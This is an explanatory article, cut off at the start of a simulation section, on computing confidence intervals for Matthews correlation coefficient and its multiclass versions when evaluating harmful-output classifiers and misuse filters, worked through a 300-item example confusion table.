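# Confidence intervals for multiclass correlation scores in the evaluation of safety classifiers

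## What does a multiclass correlation score measure, and what does its confidence interval promise?

A classifier sorts items into classes. To measure how well it does, evaluators run it on a test set of items whose true classes they know, and count how often each predicted class occurs with each true class. A correlation score summarizes these counts in a single number, which is 1 when every prediction is right and close to 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the truth. The best known is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Brian Matthews introduced in 1975 for work on protein structure. A different test set of the same kind and size would give a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the test data, that shows how large this sampling error is likely to be.

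AI developers use classifiers as safeguards. A harmful-output classifier labels another model's outputs as harmful or acceptable, sometimes in several grades or categories. A misuse filter screens users' requests for attempts at harmful use. Evaluators can test either one on a red-team set, which consists of items that people wrote or collected to probe a system for harmful behaviour. Such a set is usually not a random sample of real traffic. It can also be small, because people have to write and label the items, and the worst category may hold only a handful. A score reported to three decimals can therefore look more precise than it is, since it may be based on only ten items.

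### A table of 300 items

In an invented example, a harmful-output classifier sorts a chatbot's answers into three grades, and an evaluator compares the classifier's grades with the true grades of 300 answers.

| Predicted grade | Truly allowed | Truly borderline | Truly harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 250 | 8 | 1 | 259 |
| Borderline | 9 | 20 | 2 | 31 |
| Harmful | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
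| Total | 260 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

This is a confusion table, with predicted classes in the rows and true classes in the columns. (Some authors swap the two, which doesn't change any score below.) The diagonal holds the 250 + 20 + 7 = 277 correct predictions, so the accuracy, the share of items that the classifier gets right, is 277/300 = 0.923. Most of the 23 errors are mix-ups between allowed and borderline. Of the ten harmful answers, the classifier labels seven correctly, two as borderline and one as allowed.

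The prevalence of a class is the share of items that truly belong to it, here 3.3 percent for the harmful class. Low prevalence makes accuracy hard to interpret. A classifier that labels every answer "allowed" would have an accuracy of 260/300 = 0.867 on this set, not far below 0.923, while detecting no harmful answers.

### The score for two classes

MCC starts from a table with two classes, so for now we merge "allowed" and "borderline" into "not harmful". This leaves four counts: 7 harmful answers that the classifier labeled harmful (true positives, TP), 3 other answers that it labeled harmful (false positives, FP), 3 harmful answers that it missed (false negatives, FN), and 287 other answers that it labeled not harmful (true negatives, TN).

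MCC is the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, with one row per answer. The first column is 1 if the classifier predicts "harmful", and the second is 1 if the answer truly is harmful. The correlation is the covariance of the columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each column has a mean of 10/300, and both are 1 for 7 of the 300 answers, so the covariance is 7/300 − (10/300)² = 0.0222. Each column has a variance of (10/300) × (290/300) = 0.0322. Because the variances are equal, the product of the standard deviations is also 0.0322, and MCC is 0.0222/0.0322 = 0.690.

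Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, go through the algebra that turns the correlation into the usual formula in terms of counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the harmful class this gives (7 × 287 − 3 × 3)/√(10 × 10 × 290 × 290) = 2000/2900, again 0.690. The score runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1. It is undefined when a row or column of the two-class table is empty, as when a classifier never uses the label "harmful" or a test set contains no harmful items. The predictions or the true labels then have no variance, and the formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace each zero with a tiny number and let it shrink, which leads to a score of 0.

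### Three extensions to several classes

Three grades don't reduce to a single obvious column of zeros and ones, so people have extended MCC in different ways. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners were reporting averaged MCCs without clear definitions, and set out formulas for three versions in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*. The versions can differ a lot on the same data, so a score labeled only "multiclass MCC" is ambiguous.

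Two of them begin by splitting the problem into one-against-the-rest tables, one for each class:

| Class against the rest | TP | FP | FN | TN | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 250 | 9 | 10 | 31 | 0.729 |
| Borderline | 20 | 11 | 10 | 259 | 0.617 |
| Harmful | 7 | 3 | 3 | 287 | 0.690 |
| Sum of the three tables | 277 | 23 | 23 | 577 | 0.885 |

The macro-averaged MCC is the plain average of the class scores:

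macro-averaged MCC = (MCC₁ + MCC₂ + … + MCCᵣ) / r

where r is the number of classes. Here it comes to (0.729 + 0.617 + 0.690)/3 = 0.678. Each class has the same weight whatever its size, so the ten harmful answers count for as much as the 260 allowed ones. That is attractive if harmful answers are the point of the exercise. It also means that a third of the score depends on a class with ten members.

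The pooled MCC, which many papers call micro-averaged, applies the two-class formula to the summed counts in the last row. The result is 0.885, far above any of the three class scores that went into it. The reason is that pooling throws away everything except accuracy. Write a for accuracy, and express the summed counts as proportions of the number of test items. The true positives sum to a. Every wrong prediction is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so both of those sums equal 1 − a. The r tables together have a total of r, which leaves r − 2 + a for the true negatives. The top of the formula becomes

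a(r − 2 + a) − (1 − a)² = ra − 1

and the four sums under the square root are 1, 1, r − 1 and r − 1. Hence

pooled MCC = (r × accuracy − 1) / (r − 1)

For the running example, the pooled MCC is (3 × 0.923 − 1)/2 = 0.885, which is a linear rescaling of accuracy. The useless classifier that labels everything "allowed" gets a pooled MCC of 0.80, which would look respectable in a results table. The score also lacks the usual range of a correlation, because its lowest possible value is −1/(r − 1), or −0.5 with three grades. Tamura and colleagues object to the pooled score for both reasons, and it is hard to see a reason to report it. Readers who find one in a paper can convert it back to accuracy.

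The remaining extension, R_K, keeps more of the original idea. Jan Gorodkin proposed it in 2004 for predictions of RNA structure, where some predictions fall into a third category, "unknown". Gorodkin's web page on the coefficient (2006) gives the motive: forcing such data into two categories loses information. A "borderline" grade between "allowed" and "harmful" raises the same difficulty. Gorodkin's solution was to leave the class correlations uncomputed at first. One adds up the covariances of all the classes, adds up the variances, and divides only at the end. If pₖ is the share of items that the classifier puts in class k, and tₖ the share that truly belongs there, the result simplifies to

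R_K = (accuracy − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(1 − Σ pₖ²)(1 − Σ tₖ²)]

The sum Σ pₖtₖ is the accuracy we would expect if the classifier assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. In the running example it is (259 × 260 + 31 × 30 + 10 × 10)/300² = 0.760, which is high because nearly everything is allowed and the classifier nearly always predicts "allowed". The numerator is 0.923 − 0.760 = 0.164 and the denominator is √(0.243 × 0.238) = 0.240, so R_K = 0.681. With two classes the formula reduces to ordinary MCC. Tamura and colleagues derive the same quantity differently and call it miM\*.

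R_K and the macro average are nearly equal here, at 0.681 and 0.678, but this is a coincidence. The three classes contribute 0.085 (allowed), 0.056 (borderline) and 0.022 (harmful) to the numerator of R_K. The harmful class therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the numerator, whereas it has a one-third weight in the macro average. If the classifier were much worse on harmful answers than on the rest, the macro average would show it more clearly than R_K.

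### Cohen's kappa

Readers will often find another chance-corrected score next to MCC. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two human judges, and machine-learning researchers later took it over by treating the classifier as one judge and the true labels as the other. Its definition is

kappa = (accuracy − Σ pₖtₖ) / (1 − Σ pₖtₖ)

Kappa has the same numerator as R_K. In the running example, kappa is 0.164/0.240 = 0.681, which differs from R_K only in the fourth decimal place. The two scores are this close because the classifier assigns 259, 31 and 10 answers to the three grades, and the true totals are 260, 30 and 10. When the predicted and true totals are equal, the two denominators are equal, and so are the scores. Delgado and Tibau prove this for symmetric tables, which are a special case of tables with equal totals.

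The scores differ when a classifier uses a label much more or much less often than it should. For example, a misuse filter might flag all ten harmful requests in a set of 300, along with 60 harmless ones. Its MCC would be 0.34 and its kappa only 0.20. Delgado and Tibau explain such gaps for the two-class case by writing both scores as averages of the same two ratios, which for this filter are 1.00 and 0.11. MCC is their geometric mean and kappa is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller ratio. Kappa is never further from zero than MCC, or than R_K when there are more classes, as Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

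Researchers disagree about whether kappa or MCC is better. Delgado and Tibau want evaluators to drop kappa because they found unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa, while MCC ranks them correctly. Opitz slightly prefers kappa because its denominator is easier to interpret, and because the denominator of MCC gives an advantage to classifiers that spread their predictions unevenly. The choice hardly matters for a classifier whose predicted totals are roughly right, like the one in the running example.

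### What one item can do

Suppose the classifier had labelled one of the seven harmful answers it caught "allowed" instead, with the other 299 answers unchanged. For comparison, the last column of the next table shows the effect of instead changing the label of one correctly labelled allowed answer to "borderline".

| Score | Original table | One more harmful answer labelled allowed | One more allowed answer labelled borderline |
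|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Pooled MCC | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| R_K | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| Macro-averaged MCC | 0.678 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| Harmful-class MCC | 0.690 | 0.620 | 0.690 |

Accuracy and pooled MCC do not distinguish between the two mistakes. The first mistake lowers the harmful-class score by 0.07, which accounts for most of the drop in the macro average. Another annotator might have graded that one answer in 300 differently, or it might not have been in the set if the red team had stopped a day earlier. The reason to prefer these scores to accuracy is their sensitivity to rare classes, but that sensitivity inevitably makes them noisier when the rare class is small.

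### Is MCC a good score in the first place?

Jurman, Riccadonna and Furlanello (2012), in *A Comparison of MCC and CEN Error Measures in Multi-Class Prediction*, report that a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration chose MCC to compare about 13,000 predictive models built on gene data. They compared R_K with a score based on entropy and judged R_K the better general-purpose measure, partly because it stays at 0 for random guessing regardless of the number of classes.

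Chicco and Jurman make the most forceful case for MCC, recommending it over accuracy and F1 in every scientific field. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the classifier flags), and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). In their main example, a classifier is tested on 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. It labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy people as sick, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95 but an MCC of −0.03. They argue that MCC is high only if the classifier does well on both classes and its positive and negative predictions are both trustworthy.

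Another advantage of MCC is that it does not depend on which class is called positive. When the running example is reduced to "allowed" against the rest, F1 is 0.963 with "allowed" as the positive class and 0.765 with "not allowed" as the positive class. MCC is 0.729 in both cases.

For safety classifiers, though, the argument against F1 is weaker than the argument against accuracy. F1 misleads in the hospital example because the positive class is the common one. Evaluators of a misuse filter would normally treat harmful requests, the rare class, as positive. In the running example, F1 for the harmful class is 0.70 and MCC is 0.69. Chicco and Jurman also include a case with a rare positive class, in which a classifier finds only 2 of the 11 sick patients among 100 people. Accuracy is still 0.90, but F1 (0.29) and MCC (0.31) are both low.

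The main published objection to MCC comes from Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. MCC changes with the prevalence of the positive class and, more seriously, can be badly misleading when the reference labels contain errors. Foody simulated 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier that gets 80 percent of each class right. Its MCC is 0.41 against perfect labels. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the MCC fell to 0.26 when the label errors were independent of the classifier's errors, but rose to 0.73 when the labels and the classifier were wrong on the same cases, because each shared mistake counted as a correct classification. In the most extreme run, with 30 percent of the labels wrong in this correlated way, a classifier no better than a coin toss reached an apparent MCC of up to 0.65.

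This weakens the claim that a high MCC guarantees good performance on both classes. Foody found that recall, precision and F1 suffer as well, so going back to one of those would not avoid the problem. The source of the labels is therefore worth checking. If a language model graded the red-team set and the classifier under test is closely related to that model, the two are quite likely to share mistakes.

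Opitz's more technical complaint is that adding an error can raise the score. Suppose a poor classifier is tested on the usual 260 allowed, 30 borderline and 10 harmful answers. It labels 250 of the allowed answers "allowed", 9 "borderline" and 1 "harmful". It labels one borderline answer correctly and all the other borderline and harmful answers "allowed". Its R_K is −0.013. If we add one more harmful answer, which it labels "borderline", accuracy falls but R_K rises to 0.006. This happens because the new answer's true and predicted classes are both outside the allowed class, which strengthens the association between truth and prediction even though the label is wrong. The defect is small and cannot occur with two classes. In the running example, the same extra answer lowers R_K from 0.681 to 0.675.

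Opitz concludes that no metric is perfect and advises evaluators to justify their choice, write out the formula and report more than one number, including the recall for each class when there are only a few classes. In the running example, those recalls are 0.96, 0.67 and 0.70. The advice is sensible for safety work because the three recalls, or better still the whole table, give readers information that any single score leaves out.

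### What the interval promises

These arguments don't address sampling error, and neither does most of the literature on MCC. Chicco and Jurman, for example, rank five classifiers on data from 62 people, with gradient boosting first at an MCC of 0.55 and a decision tree second at 0.53. The test sets for these two held about a dozen people each. The scores are averages over ten runs, and the paper omits the standard deviations to keep the table simple, so readers can't judge whether the gap of 0.02 means anything. Itaya and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derived confidence intervals for the two-class score, and Tamura and colleagues extended them to the macro-averaged, pooled and R_K versions.

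The confidence interval is for the true score, which is the score the classifier would get on an endless test set. The 300 answers represent a much larger population of answers that the evaluator could have collected in the same way. In that population, each of the nine combinations of predicted and true grade has a fixed probability. Using those probabilities in the formula instead of the observed proportions gives the true score, which the score of 0.681 estimates. Tamura and colleagues assume that the test items are independent random draws from this population, but a hand-built red-team set does not meet that assumption.

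A 95 percent confidence interval is a lower and an upper limit calculated from a test set. If many evaluators each drew their own 300 answers and calculated an interval the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true score. Any particular interval either contains it or does not, and nobody can tell which from the data. The 95 percent describes the method, but it is often misread as the probability that the true score lies inside the one interval at hand. Calculating that probability would require an additional assumption about which true scores were plausible before the test.

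Accuracy is an easy example because its standard error has a simple formula, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n), where n is the number of items. In the running example, the standard error is 0.0154. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the accuracy, which covers 95 percent of a normal distribution, gives an interval from 0.893 to 0.953.

A good method for computing confidence intervals has correct coverage and narrow intervals. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true score, and it should equal the stated 95 percent. Anything lower is called undercoverage. A "95 percent" interval with 85 percent coverage misses the true score 15 times in 100 rather than 5. Width is the distance between the interval's limits, 0.060 in the accuracy example. It matters because a very wide interval can have high coverage and still be useless. An interval from −1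 to 1, for example, always contains the true MCC. Among methods with correct coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful. Collecting more data also narrows the intervals, but halving the width takes roughly four times as many items.

Nobody can observe coverage on real data, because nobody knows the true score. Researchers therefore measure it by simulation, in a world that they set up themselves:

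1. Choose a probability for each cell of the confusion table and compute the true score from these. One could take the running table as the truth, with a probability of 250/300 for the first cell and so on, so that the true R_K is exactly 0.681.
2. Have a computer draw 300 items at random with those probabilities, and fill in a new confusion table.
3. Compute the score and its interval from the new table alone.
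4. Note whether the interval contains 0.681, and how wide it is.
5. Repeat this many times, say 10,000. The share of intervals that contain 0.681 is the estimated coverage, and the average width comes out of the same run.

With 10,000 repetitions, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, so a result of 93 percent is a real shortfall. The margin is about 1.4 points with 1,000 repetitions, which is too wide to detect small differences between recipes.

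The number of harmful items varies around ten from one simulated sample to the next, mostly between 4 and 16. With smaller samples or rarer classes, it is sometimes zero, which leaves both the harmful-class MCC and the macro average undefined. Researchers can drop these unusable trials, count them as misses or assign them a score of 0, and the reported coverage depends on which they do.

A simulation also gives the coverage only for the probabilities chosen in step 1. A recipe may do very well when each class has a hundred members but poorly when one class has ten. The intervals for MCC and its extensions are asymptotic, which means that their coverage approaches 95 percent as the number of test items grows without limit. The proof does not establish how close the coverage is at 300 items.

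## How is the interval computed, and what does Fisher's z transformation change?

The simple standard error for accuracy works because accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. It doesn't apply directly to MCC, which is a ratio with a square root in the denominator. For scores like this, statisticians use the delta method, which replaces the score with an average that behaves almost identically when the counts change only a little. The intervals in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* and those of Tamura and colleagues both use this method.

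### The plain delta interval

Each step is easiest to see in the harmful-against-the-rest table. It has 7 hits, 3 false alarms, 3 misses and 287 correct rejections, and its MCC is 0.690.

The calculation starts with how much the counts vary from one test set to the next. If the 300 answers are independent draws, the four counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to more than two outcomes. If a cell's true share is s, its observed share varies around s with variance s(1 − s)/n, where n is the number of answers. Two cells with true shares s₁ and s₂ have a covariance of −s₁s₂/n, which is negative because an answer in one cell can't also be in the other. These variances and covariances form the covariance matrix of the shares. The true shares are unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed ones. The number of hits then has a standard deviation of 2.6, so a repeat of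 the test could easily produce 4 hits or 10 instead of 7.

The second ingredient is how strongly the score reacts to each count. This is the slope of the score, its rate of change as one cell's share grows. Let TP, FP, FN and TN now stand for shares of the test set instead of counts, let p be the share of answers labeled harmful and t the share truly harmful, and let D = √[p(1 − p)t(1 − t)], the denominator of MCC. The slopes are

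- hits: TN/D − (MCC/2)(1/p + 1/t)
- false alarms: −FN/D − (MCC/2)(1/p + 1/(1 − t))
- misses: −FP/D − (MCC/2)(1/t + 1/(1 − p))
- correct rejections: TP/D − (MCC/2)(1/(1 − p) + 1/(1 − t))

For a hit, this gives 0.9567/0.0322 − 0.345 × (30 + 30) = 29.69 − 20.69 = 9.00. For a false alarm, it gives −0.31 − 10.70 = −11.01. A miss has the same slope as a false alarm because p and t are equal here.

We can check the slopes against an example from the previous section, in which one hit became a miss. That moves 1/300 of the test set from a cell with slope 9.00 to one with slope −11.01, so the score should fall by 20.01/300 = 0.067. It actually fell by 0.07, from 0.690 to 0.620.

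The third step combines the two ingredients. With slopes gᵢ and shares sᵢ, multiplying the covariance matrix by the slopes on both sides leads to

variance of the score ≈ [Σ sᵢgᵢ² − (Σ sᵢgᵢ)²] / n

The expression in square brackets, called the variance term below, is simply the variance of a list of 300 numbers, in which each answer has the slope of its cell. That is the sense in which the delta method turns the score into an average. For MCC the second sum is zero, because multiplying all four shares by the same factor would leave the score unchanged. Only the first sum remains:

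| Cell | Answers | Share | Slope | Share × slope² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7 | 0.0233 | 9.00 | 1.8900 |
| False alarms | 3 | 0.0100 | −11.01 | 1.2126 |
| Misses | 3 | 0.0100 | −11.01 | 1.2126 |
| Correct rejections | 287 | 0.9567 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | 300 | 1 | | 4.3153 |

The standard error is √(4.3153/300) = 0.120. The plain delta interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.690 ± 0.235, or 0.455 to 0.925.

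This interval is very wide for a test set of 300 because 13 answers produce practically all of the variance, as the last column of the table shows. The 287 correct rejections contribute almost nothing, so the test set is in effect much smaller for this score.

### Where Fisher's transformation came from

The plain interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, which suits errors that follow a symmetric bell curve. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so a high estimate has less room for error above than below.

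In *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples* (1915), Ronald Fisher derived the exact distribution of the sample correlation r for pairs of normally distributed measurements. He treated the n values of each variable as a point in n-dimensional space, which makes r the cosine of an angle. The distribution is badly skewed in small samples. For example, the average r is only 0.59 for samples of four from a population with a correlation of 0.66. Fisher called r "highly unsatisfactory" as a scale in some respects, because its distribution becomes "extremely distorted and cramped" at high values.

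Fisher's paper proposed r/√(1 − r²) as a more natural scale. This stretches the range from (−1, 1) to the whole number line, but stretches the ends too much for the variance to stay constant. In Fisher's table for samples of 53, the variance of the new quantity grows from 0.021 when the true correlation is about 0.1 to 2.1 when it is 0.995.

Fisher (1921), in *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation*, worked with a gentler stretch, the inverse hyperbolic tangent:

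z = artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The delta method shows why this function is such a good choice for normal data. Let ρ be the true correlation. In large normal samples the variance of r is about (1 − ρ²)²/n, so high correlations have small errors. With 300 pairs, the standard error is 0.058 when ρ is 0 and 0.011 when ρ is 0.9. The slope of artanh at ρ is 1/(1 − ρ²). The variance of z is the variance of r times the squared slope, so the two factors cancel:

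(1 − ρ²)²/n × 1/(1 − ρ²)² = 1/n

The variance of z is approximately 1/n, or 1/(n − 3) as a closer approximation for small samples, and neither expression contains ρ. An analyst can therefore calculate the textbook Fisher interval without estimating a variance: compute z, add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two limits back to correlations.

Besides stabilizing the variance, Fisher's z reduces skewness. *An asymptotically optimal transform of Pearson's correlation statistic* (2019) argues that normality usually depends more on third moments, which measure skewness, than on constant variance. It is responding to Maurice Kendall's argument that stabilizing the variance should also bring the distribution closer to normal. *Box-Cox Transformations of Correlation Matrices* (2026) finds that Fisher's z is the only member of a family of related transformations that both stabilizes the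 variance and removes the leading part of the skewness.

### Why the shortcut fails for labels of 0 and 1

The textbook interval for a Pearson correlation is wrong for MCC, even though MCC is a Pearson correlation. With n = 300 and MCC = 0.690, z is 0.847 and the textbook limits on the z scale are 0.847 ± 0.114. Converted back, they give an interval from 0.625 to 0.745, which is about a quarter as wide as the plain delta interval.

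The textbook interval uses the wrong variance. Normal theory gives a variance term of (1 − 0.690²)² = 0.275, but the table of slopes gave 4.315, which is 15.7 times as large. The textbook standard error is therefore about a quarter of what it should be. If the shares in the running table were the true ones, large-sample theory implies that the "95 percent" textbook interval would cover the true correlation only about 38 percent of the time. A bigger test set with the same shares would not help, because both standard errors would shrink at the same rate.

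Statistical software commonly computes the textbook interval for any two columns of numbers. An evaluator who enters predictions and true labels as zeros and ones may get an interval of 0.625 to 0.745 without warning.

Normal theory fails here because the variance of a correlation depends on fourth moments, the averages of products of four deviations from the mean, as *The Generalized Fisher Transformation* (2026) sets out. To see this, rescale the predicted and true labels so that each column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call an answer's two rescaled values u and v. The variance term is then the average over all answers of

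[uv − ρ(u² + v²)/2]²

For normal data, this average is (1 − ρ²)². In the running example, rescaling turns "harmful" into 5.39 and "not harmful" into −0.19. For a hit, both values are 5.39 and the bracket equals 29 − 0.690 × 29 = 9.00. For a false alarm or a miss, the bracket equals −1 − 0.690 × 14.52 = −11.01. These results match the slopes from the delta method.

Normal data practically never contain a value 5.39 standard deviations from the mean, but each column has ten such values. Kurtosis, the usual measure of such extreme values, is the average fourth power of the rescaled values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 28 for the harmful label.

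The cancellation can still hold when the data contain extreme values. For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and some heavy-tailed relatives, *Box-Cox Transformations of Correlation Matrices* gives the variance of r as the normal-theory value times a constant. Fisher's z therefore has the same variance at every ρ, and only the level of that variance needs correcting. Binary labels don't follow an elliptical distribution. The next table shows the variance term of z for different true scores and prevalences, assuming that the classifier flags the right number of items. The textbook interval uses 1 for this term throughout.

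| True MCC | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 42.3 |

The textbook formula is right in the first row, where predictions and truth are unrelated. In the other rows it understates the variance, and the error grows as the score rises and as the class gets rarer. Safety evaluators would usually be working near the bottom right of the table, where scores are high and the class is rare.

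Fisher's z transformation (artanh) does not stabilize the variance of MCC, even when the classes are balanced. If half the items are harmful and the classifier flags half of all items, the variance term for MCC is 1 − ρ². The transformation divides this term by (1 − ρ²)², which leaves 1/(1 − ρ²), so it overcorrects. An arcsine transformation would stabilize the variance in this case, but not at other prevalences.

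*A family of divergence-based correlation measures for contingency tables under bivariate normality* (2026) applies artanh to a different correlation measure for tables of counts. The variance again depends on the true value after the transformation, and the paper uses a delta-method variance instead of 1/(n − 3).

### What simulations on non-normal data found

Most simulations of the textbook interval use continuous measurements. The interval can be inaccurate even for these, though they are less extreme than a column of zeros with a few ones. *Optimal-order bounds on the rate of convergence to normality* (2009) cites Monte Carlo work by Berry and Mielke, who found that skewness or heavy tails made the normal approximation to z much less accurate when the true correlation was not zero. With strong skewness and heavy tails, a nominal 95 percent interval can cover the true correlation less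 than 70 percent of the time.

More data can make the coverage worse because the variance is wrong. A larger sample makes the distribution of z more normal, but it does not make 1/(n − 3) the right variance. When the true correlation is zero and the variables are independent, the formula is right for large samples, as in the first row of the table above, and more data improves the coverage.

Moss (2026) warns in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that coverage can become arbitrarily poor when the data are not normal. Moss's interval, for correlations corrected for measurement error, uses the normal-theory variance of r but no Fisher transformation. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, a true correlation of 0.9 and unreliable measurements, its coverage was between 87 and 92 percent. This evidence is indirect, because the interval also includes the uncertainty of the reliability estimates,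 but it shows that the problem comes from the normal-theory variance, not from artanh.

One remedy is to keep the transformation and replace the variance. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the Pearson correlation via skewness and kurtosis* (Bishara, Li and Nash, 2018) presents two such intervals for non-normal data, based on the large-sample distribution of z. This is easier for MCC, because the four counts of the confusion table determine all the moments.

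### Fisher's z interval for MCC

Fisher's z interval takes the standard error from the delta method and uses artanh only to change the scale. For the harmful class, it takes four steps:

1. Transform the score: artanh(0.690) = 0.847.
2. Multiply the plain standard error by the slope of artanh, 1/(1 − 0.690²) = 1.907. This gives 0.120 × 1.907 = 0.229.
3. Go 1.96 of these standard errors to either side, from 0.399 to 1.296.
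4. Convert both limits back with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1). The result is 0.379 to 0.861.

The Fisher interval has almost the same width as the plain one (0.481 against 0.470) but sits lower, extending 0.311 below the score and 0.171 above it. Converting back from the z scale works for a single score, but the difference between two scores needs a separate method.

The asymmetry is justified because the true standard error depends on the true score, whereas the plain interval uses a standard error of 0.120 in both directions. Suppose the true MCC were 0.925, the upper limit of the plain interval, with the same prevalence and a classifier that flags the right number of answers. The standard error would then be only 0.062, and the observed 0.690 would lie 3.8 standard errors below the true score. If the true MCC were 0.455, the lower limit, the standard error would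 be 0.141, and the observed score would lie only 1.7 standard errors above the true score. The plain interval therefore includes high values that fit the data badly and leaves out some low values that fit reasonably well.

The limits of Fisher's z interval are better placed. The same calculation puts the observed score 2.0 standard errors below a true MCC of 0.861 and 2.2 above a true MCC of 0.379, both fairly close to the intended 1.96. This check is rough because it assumes normal errors for a score that depends on about ten harmful answers, but it suggests that artanh moves the interval in the right direction even though it no longer stabilizes the variance. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* cites the skewness of the score as the reason for trying the transformation. Simulations are needed to measure how much it improves coverage.

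Fisher's z interval also keeps its limits between −1 and 1. Suppose the classifier had done better, with 9 hits, 1 false alarm, 1 miss and 289 correct rejections. Its MCC would be 0.897 with a standard error of 0.073, and the plain interval would run from 0.754 to 1.039, past the largest possible score. An evaluator could cut it off at 1, but the lower limit would still be too close to the score. Fisher's z interval would run from 0.623 to 0.975. Fisher's method fails at a perfect score, because artanh(1) is infinite. The plain method isn't much better there, because its standard error is zero and its interval shrinks to the single point 1.

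### Intervals for the three-class scores

The recipe for R_K is the same, with nine cells instead of four. Let pₖ and tₖ again be the predicted and true shares of class k, and write A = 1 − Σ pₖ² and B = 1 − Σ tₖ². For answers with predicted class i and true class j, the slope of R_K is

(c − tᵢ − pⱼ)/√(AB) + R_K × (pᵢ/A + tⱼ/B)

where c is 1 for a correct prediction (i = j) and 0 for an error. The average slope is not zero this time, so the second sum in the variance formula matters. The next table gives the slopes after subtracting their average of 1.83. Dividing an entry by 300 gives the approximate effect on R_K of adding one answer to that cell.

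| Predicted grade | Truly allowed | Truly borderline | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 0.04 | −3.16 | −3.05 |
| Borderline | −3.06 | 2.07 | −2.00 |
| Harmful | −2.98 | −2.02 | 2.25 |

Averaging the squares of these numbers over the 300 answers gives a variance term of 1.065 and a standard error of 0.060. The plain interval for R_K is 0.564 to 0.798, and Fisher's z interval is 0.546 to 0.781. The variance term is 3.7 times the normal-theory value, a smaller discrepancy than for the harmful class but still too large to ignore.

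R_K has half the standard error of the harmful-class MCC because it depends mostly on answers that don't involve the "harmful" grade. The 17 mix-ups between allowed and borderline account for 51 percent of R_K's variance, and the 20 correct borderline answers account for 27 percent. The 13 answers with "harmful" as their true or predicted grade account for only 22 percent. A narrow interval for R_K is therefore not evidence that the evaluator has measured performance on harmful answers precisely. According to the slopes, adding a harmful answer labeled "allowed" also lowers R_K slightly less than adding a borderline answer labeled "allowed", though most safety teams would consider the first mistake worse.

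For the macro-averaged MCC, the slope of each cell is the average of its three one-against-the-rest slopes. For example, an allowed answer labeled "harmful" is a miss for the allowed class, a false alarm for the harmful class and a correct rejection for the borderline class. Tamura and colleagues derive the resulting variance, which also accounts for the correlation between the three class scores. The class scores have standard errors of 0.059 (allowed), 0.076 (borderline) and 0.120 (harmful), and the average of the three scores has a standard error of 0.064. Here the same 13 answers account for 58 percent of the variance.

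| Score | Value | Standard error | Plain delta interval | Fisher's z interval | Textbook Fisher interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-class MCC | 0.690 | 0.120 | 0.455 to 0.925 | 0.379 to 0.861 | 0.625 to 0.745 |
| R_K | 0.681 | 0.060 | 0.564 to 0.798 | 0.546 to 0.781 | 0.615 to 0.737 |
| Macro-averaged MCC | 0.678 | 0.064 | 0.553 to 0.804 | 0.533 to 0.785 | 0.612 to 0.735 |

The textbook intervals in the last column are almost equally wide because their formula uses only the score and the number of items. The formula gives a score the same interval whether that score depends on ten harmful answers or on all 300.

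Rescaling the limits for accuracy gives the plain interval for the pooled MCC, 0.840 to 0.930, so there are no slopes to compute. Tamura and colleagues also apply artanh to this score, but the case for doing so is weaker because artanh is designed for scores that range from −1 to 1, and the pooled score's minimum is higher than −1.

Switching from the plain interval to Fisher's z lowers each limit by about 0.02 for R_K and the macro average, a difference that would rarely change anyone's opinion of a classifier. For the harmful class, it lowers the limits by 0.06 to 0.08. An evaluator who requires a lower limit of at least 0.4 for the harmful class would pass this classifier with the plain interval and fail it with Fisher's z.

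## How much does the transformation improve coverage in simulations?

Two simulation studies have compared the coverage of the plain delta interval with that of Fisher's z interval. One examined the two-class MCC, and the other examined its multiclass versions.

### Two classes

In *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, Itaya and colleagues simulated test sets with prevalences of 10 and 50 percent, true MCCs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and six sizes from 50 to 10,000. They drew a million test sets for each combination, so random error shifts a coverage figure by at most 0.1 percentage points.

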